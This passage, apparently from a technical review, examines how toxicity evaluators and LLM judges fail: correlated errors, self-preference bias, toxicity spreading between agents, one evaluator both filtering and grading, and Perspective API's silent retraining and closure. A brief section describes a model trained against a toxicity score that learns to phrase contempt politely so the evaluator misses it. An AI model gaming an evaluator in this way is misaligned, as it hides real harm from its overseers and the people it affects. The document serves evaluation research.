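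Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several verdicts from the same judge with randomness turned on. On one set of paired answers, the correlation between errors across repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. If the example evaluator's errors had a correlation of 0.7, a second random pass would still miss 112 of the 150 toxic texts that the first pass missed.

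A popular way to save money is to send only the first judge's uncertain verdicts to a more expensive judge. This cannot correct the first judge's confident errors, and sending those on too might not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two cheap models that return only probabilities with three LLM judges on 5,003 human-labelled judgements, from tasks that included grading essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. When one of the cheap models, Jev, was confidently wrong, the LLM judges repeated its answer 96.0% of the time, against 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

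Referring uncertain verdicts to these LLM judges therefore gained at most 2.7 points of accuracy over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the thresholds. The labels may explain part of the overlap, since most judges gave lower marks than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. The cascade could still save money, because the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the cheap models.

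The nearest evidence on safety verdicts is mixed. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, all seven judges missed most of the unsafe replies written as acrostics, in which the first letters or characters of the lines carry a message. Other failures were specific to one judge. A second judge can therefore help with some kinds of text but not others. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much a second judge will help, so an operator choosing one should label a sample of the texts that the first judge passed and compare how many of the unsafe ones each candidate catches.

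### When a judge assesses its own model's output

Shared errors are a particular concern when the same model, or a closely related one, both writes and judges the text. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this a conflict of interest in safety evaluation. A judge may favour its own output because something about the text's origin biases its judgement, or because it cannot detect a mistake that it also could not avoid making.

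*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tasks where a program could check the answer. It compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed output with how often it wrongly passed failed output from unrelated models. On instructions such as "no commas", the ratio of these two rates was above 1 for eleven of twelve judges, but mostly by amounts that chance could explain. On programming problems, it was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. A committee of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. On medical conversations, GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a group of judges did.

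The large ratio for GPT-5 may partly reflect problem difficulty, because a strong model tends to fail on hard problems, where errors are difficult to spot in anyone's solution. Pombal and colleagues report that the preference remains when they control for difficulty, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest the effect is smaller. They repeated earlier experiments in which a judge chose between its own inferior answer and a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers.

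Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, found that judges were more likely to endorse wrong answers from models whose errors resembled their own, with a correlation of about 0.5. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

None of these studies measured toxicity. A judge might even be stricter with its own model's toxic output, because safety training teaches a model both to avoid such text and to recognise it. Using a judge from another company is still a sensible precaution, but it doesn't replace measuring the judge's true and false positive rates separately on each model's output.

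### What toxic text does to later stages

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how one toxic message affects the messages that follow. They simulated online discussions in which several GPT-4o-mini agents replied to a post in turn. They ran the discussion of each of 200 posts twice, changing only the first agent's prompt, which told it to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. The later agents' prompt only asked them to take part as engaged users. Detoxify then scored the later agents' messages for toxicity from 0 to 1.

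| What the later agents saw | Rise in their average toxicity after a hostile start |
|---|---:|
| The whole discussion | 0.268 |
| Only the message they were answering | 0.166 |
| That message and a running summary | 0.168 |
| Only the running summary | 0.012 |

Toxic text from earlier stages clearly affected later generation, and most of the effect came from the toxic text itself. The effect of the summaries is more controversial. Every summary scored below 0.5 for toxicity, so a filter at that threshold would have passed them all. Yet when agents saw both the summary and the previous message, the messages they then wrote had an average toxicity of 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the others. Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering, because summarising removes the insults but keeps the hostile framing.

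The previous message could explain much of that gap, since agents still saw it in full. When agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097 by this measure, but the average toxicity of all later messages rose by just 0.012. It is unclear why the two figures differ so much when every summary was below the threshold. With Llama 3.1 8B, which saw both the summary and the previous message, the gap after clean summaries was 0.015, about a tenth of GPT-4o-mini's. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that raw toxic text spreads, but much weaker evidence that harmless-looking summaries spread toxicity on their own.

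Where the pipeline cleaned the text also mattered. Redacting toxic messages before they entered the discussion or the summary cut the rise from 0.168 to 0.003, while rewriting the summaries afterwards cut it to 0.024. Cleaning early is good advice, although it had an extra advantage here because it also kept the next agent from reading the hostile message.

With Llama 3.1 8B, filtering the agents' output lowered the average toxicity of the last message from 0.121 to 0.020. But the later messages as a whole were still 0.061 more toxic after a hostile start, compared with 0.130 without the filter. Grading only the last message would have overstated how well the filter worked.

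Detoxify tends to flag harmless comments containing the word "you", and an agent that objects to an insult will probably address the person who wrote it, so all these figures may be inflated. Human labels for a few hundred messages would show how much of the rise is real.

Other evidence is less direct. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* found that the kind of toxicity in a prompt often reappears in the response. But this finding comes from a few arbitrarily chosen responses that already had high toxicity scores, so it doesn't show how often a toxic prompt leads to a toxic response. Rewriting doesn't reliably stop the spread in conversations. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), models removed toxicity much less successfully from multi-turn conversations than from single messages, and even GPT-4o and Qwen-Max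 scored below 56% on the sentence-level measure.

A judge can also overlook toxic content because an earlier stage was only supposed to transform it. *Who Judges the Judges?* describes a guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, that let through the translation of a harmful statement, apparently because translation is a harmless task. The calibration set for a pipeline that translates or summarises before judging should include such cases. It is unclear whether toxic text also affects a judge's verdict on the next text.

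An earlier verdict can also become part of a later stage's input. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) give the example of an agent that calls a "risk expert" tool, which is another language model, and treats its opinion as an observation. They argue that passing an opinion through a tool adds no evidence, and that a better model wouldn't solve the problem. Their argument is conceptual and has no data, and it goes too far if it means that a model's verdict can never count as evidence. A flag from the example evaluator is evidence of toxicity, whichever component passes it on. But their warning is another reason to leave the first judge's verdict out of the second judge's prompt.

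### Choosing a decision rule

When several evaluators judge the same text, the pipeline needs a rule for combining their verdicts. The table compares five rules for the usual 10,000 texts and three evaluators with the example error rates. It gives results for independent errors and for errors with a correlation of 0.39, using the beta-binomial distribution, which predicted the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' repeated votes well. The results for the last rule are based on the assumption that the person always decides correctly.

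| Rule | Toxic texts kept, independent | Harmless texts removed, independent | Toxic texts kept, correlated | Harmless texts removed, correlated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One evaluator decides | 150 | 720 | 150 | 720 |
| Remove if any evaluator flags (veto) | 3 | 1,992 | 45 | 1,401 |
| Remove if a majority flags | 61 | 164 | 126 | 571 |
| Remove only if all three flag | 386 | 5 | 279 | 188 |
| Send disagreements to a person | 3 | 5 | 45 | 188 |

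A majority vote is far better than one evaluator when errors are independent but only slightly better when they are correlated, and it costs three times as much either way. The veto suits an operator who wants to keep toxic text out of training data and can accept losing harmless documents, but it would annoy users if it blocked replies in a chat product. Referral looks best in the table, but a person would have to read 2,370 texts if the errors were independent and 1,446 if they were correlated. The second number is lower because evaluators with correlated errors agree more often, including when they are all wrong.

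A pipeline can also average the evaluators' scores, but its error rates then depend on the whole distribution of scores. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three evaluators give a text 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40. The average is 0.60, so the pipeline flags the text even though two of the three scores are below the threshold. This is useful if the high score comes from the only evaluator that recognizes a slur, but harmful if that evaluator is overconfident. An operator who averages scores should first check that a score of 0.9 means roughly the same thing for each evaluator.

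Giving more accurate judges more weight can help. When Kuai and colleagues had three judges check answers to exam questions, a majority vote was right 84.7% of the time. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised this to 88.1%, and also giving less weight to judges with similar errors raised it only slightly further, to 88.2%.

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) kept the judge and the candidate answers fixed and changed the rule for choosing an answer. The judge was a small DeepSeek-R1 model. The study tested reasoning, not toxicity, with questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents.

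| Rule | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, 30 further questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Take the first answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Take the majority answer | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| The judge chooses freely | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| The judge needs evidence to overrule the majority | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

Under the last rule, the HotpotQA pipeline keeps the majority answer if it appears in the source documents. If it doesn't, the judge's choice replaces it, provided that choice appears there word for word. If neither appears, a newly derived answer can replace them if it appears word for word in the documents. On the 30 further questions, the pipeline kept the majority answer 22 times and replaced it 8 times. Two of the replacements corrected a wrong answer, and none turned a right answer into a wrong one.

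Zhang and colleagues conclude that limiting what a judge may overrule takes fewer resources than making it more accurate. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. The judge did a striking 10 points worse than the majority vote, but that is a difference of three questions out of 30. The last rule changes the judge's authority but can also use new answers that the other rules don't have. On the maths problems, it uses the new answer whenever the software can read it, so the gain there is little evidence about how to use a judge's preferences.

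The idea could still apply to toxicity. A pipeline could let one judge overrule a panel only if that judge quotes a passage that meets the written specification. The software could check that the passage is in the text, but not that it is toxic, so this rule would be weaker than one that checks a calculation. It would also work poorly for toxicity that depends on the whole text, such as a story whose moral is that some group deserves contempt.

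### Finding the stage at fault

When a pipeline delivers toxic text or blocks too much harmless text, an operator can find where to intervene by replacing the verdicts of one stage at a time.

1. List every component that scores, filters, ranks or rewrites text. Li and colleagues' healthcare review warns of "hidden judges", such as a retrieval step that selects which documents a model sees.
2. Give each text an identifier and log its path: the input and raw output at every stage, the verdict, score and threshold, the model version, and any default that the code used when it couldn't read an answer.
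3. Draw a random sample of the original inputs, including ones that an early stage removed, and have people label the text at each judging stage without seeing the verdicts.
4. Replace one stage's verdicts with the human labels, rerun every later stage, label the new output and compare the final outcomes. Then restore that stage and move on to the next.
5. Rerun the unchanged pipeline too, to see how much the outcomes vary by chance.

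The log of raw outputs is easy to neglect. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and the accuracy of some pairs rose by around 30 points after the first round. But the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict. Nobody had saved the raw responses, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate and how much from recovering unreadable votes.

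In an invented example, a pipeline filters 10,000 discussion threads, of which 1,000 are toxic, and a model writes a reply to each thread that passes. The replies are toxic 40% of the time when the thread is toxic and 2% of the time when it is harmless. A final judge then blocks the replies it flags. The filter and the judge both have the example error rates.

| Run | Toxic replies delivered | Harmless replies delivered |
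|---|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 34 | 7,548 |
| Human labels replace the filter's verdicts | 27 | 8,114 |
| Human labels replace the judge's verdicts | 0 | 8,204 |
| Human labels replace both | 0 | 8,820 |

Even a perfect filter would prevent only 7 of the 34 toxic replies, because 25 of them follow harmless threads. Its main benefit would be 566 more harmless replies. An operator who wanted fewer toxic replies should therefore work on the generator or the final judge.

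The zero for the final judge shows what that judge could prevent, not what caused the toxic replies, because perfect labels at the last stage will always stop every toxic reply, wherever the toxicity came from. A run with a realistic alternative judge would give a more useful estimate. To find the cause, the operator can trace each toxic reply back through the log and check whether it followed a toxic thread.

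In this example, a random sample of 500 threads would lead to only about two toxic replies. The operator can therefore sample more heavily from threads that led to flagged replies and weight the results, as with a calibration set.

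## When one evaluator filters, trains and grades the same system

Developers often use one evaluator at several stages of a pipeline because it saves money and makes the scores comparable. But an evaluator is very poor at finding toxic text it has already missed. If it filters a system's output and then grades what is left, the system can get a perfect score while still delivering toxic text.

### How an evaluator hides its own misses

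Suppose the example evaluator filters the usual 10,000 texts and removes the 1,570 it flags. That leaves 8,430 texts, of which 150 (1.8%) are toxic. The table shows what different graders would report about them. The last column applies the Rogan-Gladen correction with the usual TPR of 85% and FPR of 8%.

| Grader | Flags | Reported rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The same deterministic evaluator | 0 | 0% | −10.4% |
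| Another evaluator with independent errors | 790 | 9.4% | 1.8% |
| Another evaluator with errors correlated at 0.39 | 482 | 5.7% | −3.0% |
| People who label every text correctly | 150 | 1.8% | not needed |

The zero in the first row doesn't measure toxicity, because it would still be zero if the filter had missed 1,000 toxic texts. The correction can't fix this, since the evaluator's TPR and FPR are both zero on texts it has already passed.

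Using a different evaluator as the grader gives the right answer after correction only if its errors are independent of the filter's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.39, as Kohli measured on another task, the grader would catch 52% of the remaining toxic texts and flag 4.9% of the harmless ones. An operator therefore has to measure the grader's error rates on the filtered output, not on the original collection.

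The problem is milder when the evaluator filters training data instead of output, because the trained model writes new text and the evaluator can still flag some of it. But the model has learned from whatever kinds of toxicity the evaluator tends to miss, so the grade will probably still be too favourable.

### Training against the score

A developer can also reward a model during training for replies with low toxicity scores. The model can earn this reward by writing fewer toxic replies, but it can also earn it without making its replies less toxic, by expressing the same contempt politely or by avoiding harmless words that the evaluator wrongly flags.

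In this invented example, the evaluator flags every openly abusive reply but only a quarter of the politely contemptuous ones. The model writes 10,000 replies before training and 10,000 after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Openly abusive replies | 800 | 50 |
| Politely contemptuous replies | 200 | 500 |
| All toxic replies | 1,000 | 550 |
| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 720 | 95 |
| Share of replies flagged | 15.7% | 2.7% |
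| Evaluator's TPR | 85% | 32% |

The training reduced toxic replies by 45%, but the flag rate fell by 83%, which makes the improvement look almost twice as large. The evaluator hasn't changed. Its TPR fell because most of the toxicity the model now writes is the kind the evaluator misses, so error rates measured before the training no longer apply. Choosing the lowest-scoring of several candidate replies has a similar effect without changing the model.

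### Perspective API at both ends

Perspective API is the best-documented case of an evaluator with several roles. In Hartmann and colleagues' survey, 29 papers used it to filter training data, 61 to evaluate language models, 83 as a baseline for comparing classifiers, and 50 to study online discussion. The survey also includes 18 critiques of it.

RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective API's scores to select its sentences, taking 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. It used the API again to label the sentences' openings as toxic or non-toxic and to grade what models wrote next. A developer who had also filtered the training data with Perspective API would have relied on it at every step.

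Hartmann and colleagues argue that errors compound over a model's life. Perspective API wrongly flagged a disproportionate amount of African-American English and text about LGBT people as toxic. A filter based on it removes such text from the training data, so the model becomes worse at understanding and writing it. When Perspective API then grades the model, the score doesn't show this decline, because a model that rarely mentions gay people gets fewer false flags.

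This mechanism is plausible, but the survey doesn't measure the size of the effect. It assigns each paper one main use, so the counts of 29 and 61 don't show how many systems used Perspective API as both filter and grader. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on qualitative evidence.

The effect must also depend heavily on the threshold. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied Perspective API to web sentences that mention named people and removed those scoring 0.8 or more. This removed 0.13% of the mentions of Western women and 0.11% of the mentions of every other group in the study. A filter that mild can hardly change what a model learns about women. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter, by contrast, removed 78% of documents.

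### When people checked the scores

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues selected outputs with their own BERT classifier so that Perspective API wouldn't both filter and grade them. But they filtered the training data with Perspective API, because it most closely matched the automatic evaluation. The BERT classifier and Perspective API weren't fully independent either, since the classifier was trained on comments that Jigsaw had labelled.

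They tested a third method, PPLM, which uses a small toxicity detector to steer the model's internal activations during generation. The table shows Perspective API's toxicity probabilities.

| Method | After toxic openings | After non-toxic openings |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output selection | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

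People then rated 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three raters per continuation. Their average ratings largely fell along with the automatic scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But high scores became less trustworthy. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be harmless. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

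The drop in precision is more simply explained by the models writing less toxic text than by their learning to evade Perspective API. Evasion would produce toxic text with low scores, but these false flags are harmless text with high scores. A developer who keeps pushing the score down may get a model that avoids mentioning gay people, with little further reduction in toxicity.

The automatic scores also suggested a difference between dialects that the raters didn't find. With the strictest filter, the toxicity probability was 0.22 when the openings were tweets in African-American English and 0.14 when they were tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. The raters' average toxicity scores were 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. They rated only 100 continuations per setting, so they could have missed a small difference.

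### What detoxification cost

Filtering made the model worse at predicting text, as measured by its loss, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the words that come next. With the strictest filter, the 1.4-billion-parameter model had about as high a loss as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Some of the increase in loss may come from training on 78% fewer documents. A model trained on a random 22% of the documents would have been a useful control.

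The smaller dataset doesn't explain why the model's loss rose more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about actors and actresses equally well, but afterwards its loss had risen more for sentences about actresses. The loss also rose more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, with the largest rise for Hispanic Americans. It rose more for tweets in African-American English than for the other tweets, too.

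Output selection raised the loss by similar amounts for every group, but this is weak evidence that it treats groups alike. Welbl and colleagues proved that if every text has at least a probability *p* of passing an output filter, the loss per token can rise by at most −ln(*p*) ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text. Suppose a filter gave each 100-token text about women a 1% chance of passing. The loss on those texts would rise by no more than 0.046, even though the filter would remove nearly all of them. An operator would therefore need to count the texts a filter removes to find out whether it suppresses text about a group.

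### What other filters remove

Filtering is still common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content before training. But outsiders can rarely check such filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most of the recent ones don't release the code or data needed to reproduce their filtering. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention harm filters at all. Readers of such reports can't tell whether the evaluator that graded a model had also filtered its training data.

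Most filters that Stranisci and Hardmeier could test removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The word list behind C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Pornography probably explains part of this gap, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed.

A later audit suggests that using different evaluators for filtering and grading may not expose such a bias. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four training-data filters and three guard models on web sentences that mention a gender or a region. The table shows how often two of the guard models flagged sentences that at least one filter had flagged.

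| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Men | 19.4% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 68.3% |

The C4 word list and the third guard model, MD-Judge, showed the same pattern. If a developer filtered with the word list and graded with one of these guard models, the grade would tend to confirm the filtering. However, the sentences aren't matched pairs, so some of the gaps may reflect real differences in content, such as more sexual advertising in the sentences about women.

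Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged. These figures are not error rates for the flags, because the 500 sentences were chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed, and the annotators had to decide whether to remove a document, not whether it was toxic. They could reasonably keep an offensive political opinion because a model should know that people hold it.

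### Does removing toxic data make a model safer?

Removing toxic training data can make a model safer. *DATE-LM* (2025) compared models trained only on harmless data with models trained on the same kind of data plus a small share of unsafe examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the unsafe examples raised the rate of unsafe behaviour, as judged by GPT-4o, from 32.0% to 40.7% on one set of prompts and from 62.0% to 86.0% on another. Llama 3.1 8B was already a finished model, so this is evidence about further training, not about the web text that a model first learns from.

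Toxic text in that first stage, called pretraining, may have a different effect. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, adding between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others, and steering, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. The table gives average toxicity on prompts from two datasets, as scored by Perspective API from 0 to 100.

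| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean data | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean data | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but every treatment more effective. Li and colleagues argue that a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, so a treatment can target it more precisely. In support of this, simple detectors recognised toxicity slightly better when trained on the activations of a model with 25% 4chan text than on those of the clean model.

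Strong steering makes the benefit look larger than it is, because it also raised the loss to 3.23 for the model with 4chan text, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the clean model under medium steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was less toxic on ToxiGen (16.3 against 28.3), about as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, and had a slightly lower loss.

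The claim that toxic data also protects against attacks is weaker. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also has the problem this section describes, because Perspective API was its only measure of toxicity. Some of the steered text may be toxic in ways that it misses, and human ratings of a few hundred outputs would have shown how much.

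Another study, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), found that filtering alone can make a model comply with more harmful requests. The researchers scored web text with classifiers based on labels from a GPT-4 model. Training only on the safest text raised the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding unsafe text that a language model had rewritten with explanations and context lowered it to 33.6%. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child. The full method, which also included examples of refusals and tags marking harmful passages, lowered the rate to 8.4%. These figures measure compliance with harmful requests, which overlaps only partly with toxicity.

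Filtering seems to work better against specialised knowledge than against toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats gave lasting protection, and suggests that models may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. A model can't easily reconstruct laboratory details it has never read, but it can assemble an insult from ordinary words. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing only the medical tokens from documents made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, while removing whole documents made it harder. The paper argues that toxicity is a harder case because a model meets the same words in harmless contexts.

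Later training can also undo the benefit of a filter. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, further training on only safe images increased the share of unsafe output, regardless of the original training data. This may not hold for text, but a developer should still judge a filter by how the finished system behaves, because a filter that makes the base model look better may make the final model harder to control.

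### Silent retraining

A system's grade can also change because the evaluator has changed. Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without giving users a version number or announcing every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*.

In RealToxicityPrompts, the number of openings labelled toxic fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in 2023. The paper reports a 49% drop, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Many of the changes were clearly improvements. The score for an opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the new version caught swear words inside longer words that the old one had missed.

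Updating an evaluator makes old results misleading even when the new scores are more accurate. UDDIA, a detoxification method from 2022 by Yang and colleagues, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months after publication, the figure was 23.6%. A competing method tested after the update could have looked almost ten points better than UDDIA's published result without being any less toxic.

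Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, the large comparison by Liang and colleagues. On its main toxicity metric, 13 models' results changed, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place. The ranks exaggerate the change because many models were nearly tied. Text-curie-001's share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the shares for the least toxic models hardly changed. But the rescoring could have changed which model a developer picked when choosing between two in the middle of the table.

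Updating only some of the scores creates another error. Researchers often scored new continuations by the newer standard but kept the 2020 labels for the openings. Many openings labelled "toxic" were harmless by the newer standard, so models seemed less likely to respond to toxic text with more toxic text than they really were.

### The closure and what replaces it

Perspective API closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw offers no help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to use it to score a new model's output or check an old score. To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and released 5.9 million sets of scores. The archive contains record identifiers instead of texts. It also gives the date of each query, because there was no version number to record.

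The archive lets researchers compare a new evaluator with Perspective API on the same texts, but they can't use it to extend an old benchmark to new models, because those models will write texts that aren't in it. The archived scores also include Perspective API's mistakes, so a replacement trained to reproduce them would carry the same mistakes into later filtering, training and grading.

LLM judges solve some of these problems. An operator can download an open model, keep the exact file and run it again years later, which was never possible with Perspective API. Hosted judges are less dependable because the vendor can change them. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI's moderation service offers a "latest" model that can change without the user doing anything. A vendor's upgrade to a judge model also caused the sudden drop in MagicSchool's pass rate.

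Replacing Perspective API doesn't necessarily make the evaluation independent. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's datasets, so it shares much of the same definition of toxicity. Language models can also fill several roles at once. Maini and colleagues trained their filter on a GPT-4 model's labels, and *DATE-LM* used GPT-4o as its grader. A developer who combined the two would be using closely related models both to choose what to remove and to judge whether the removal had worked.

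Even guard models from different companies can make similar judgements. In Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues' audit, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.60). Each also had a kappa of about 0.50 with the C4 word list, which flags sexual words regardless of context. Llama Guard 3 agreed less with all three, so it might be a more independent grader for a system filtered with that list, though not necessarily a more accurate one.

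### Safeguards and their costs

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that no tool should both label training data and grade the models built from it. This is a good rule, but a separate grader needs its own calibration on the filtered output, where toxic texts are rare. At a prevalence of 1.8%, an operator would have to label about 5,600 random texts by hand to find 100 toxic ones. The operator could use those same labels to estimate the toxicity rate directly to within about 0.4 percentage points. A separate grader is therefore most useful for frequent checks and for finding suspicious texts, while the published rate should come from human labels.

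Those labels must stay out of training. At that prevalence, an operator who labels 500 texts would find about nine toxic ones, and the 95% interval for the toxicity rate would run from roughly 0.8% to 3.4%. If the developer tries ten versions of a system and keeps the one that does best on the labelled texts, those labels were used to select the system, so the developer needs new ones for the final grade. Labelling also exposes people to abuse. Welbl and colleagues let their annotators decline the work or mix it with other tasks, and some declined.

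Keeping the same version of an evaluator makes results comparable over time, but it also preserves the evaluator's mistakes and leaves it without information about new slurs. An operator who replaces an evaluator should run the old and new versions on the same texts, so that readers can see how much of a change in results comes from the evaluator. For a hosted model, the operator has to do this before the vendor withdraws the old version.

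Rescoring old outputs is the most reliable way to compare an old system with a new one, but it requires saving every output and can be expensive if the judge is a large model. For benchmarks, Pozzobon and colleagues suggest rescoring a fixed control set whenever a new model is added, and rescoring everything only if the control scores have changed. If the evaluator is deterministic, any changed score means it has been updated. If its scores vary between runs, the operator has to compare the changes with those from an ordinary repeat run. Researchers who still have old outputs graded by Perspective API can rescore them with it only until the end of December 2026.
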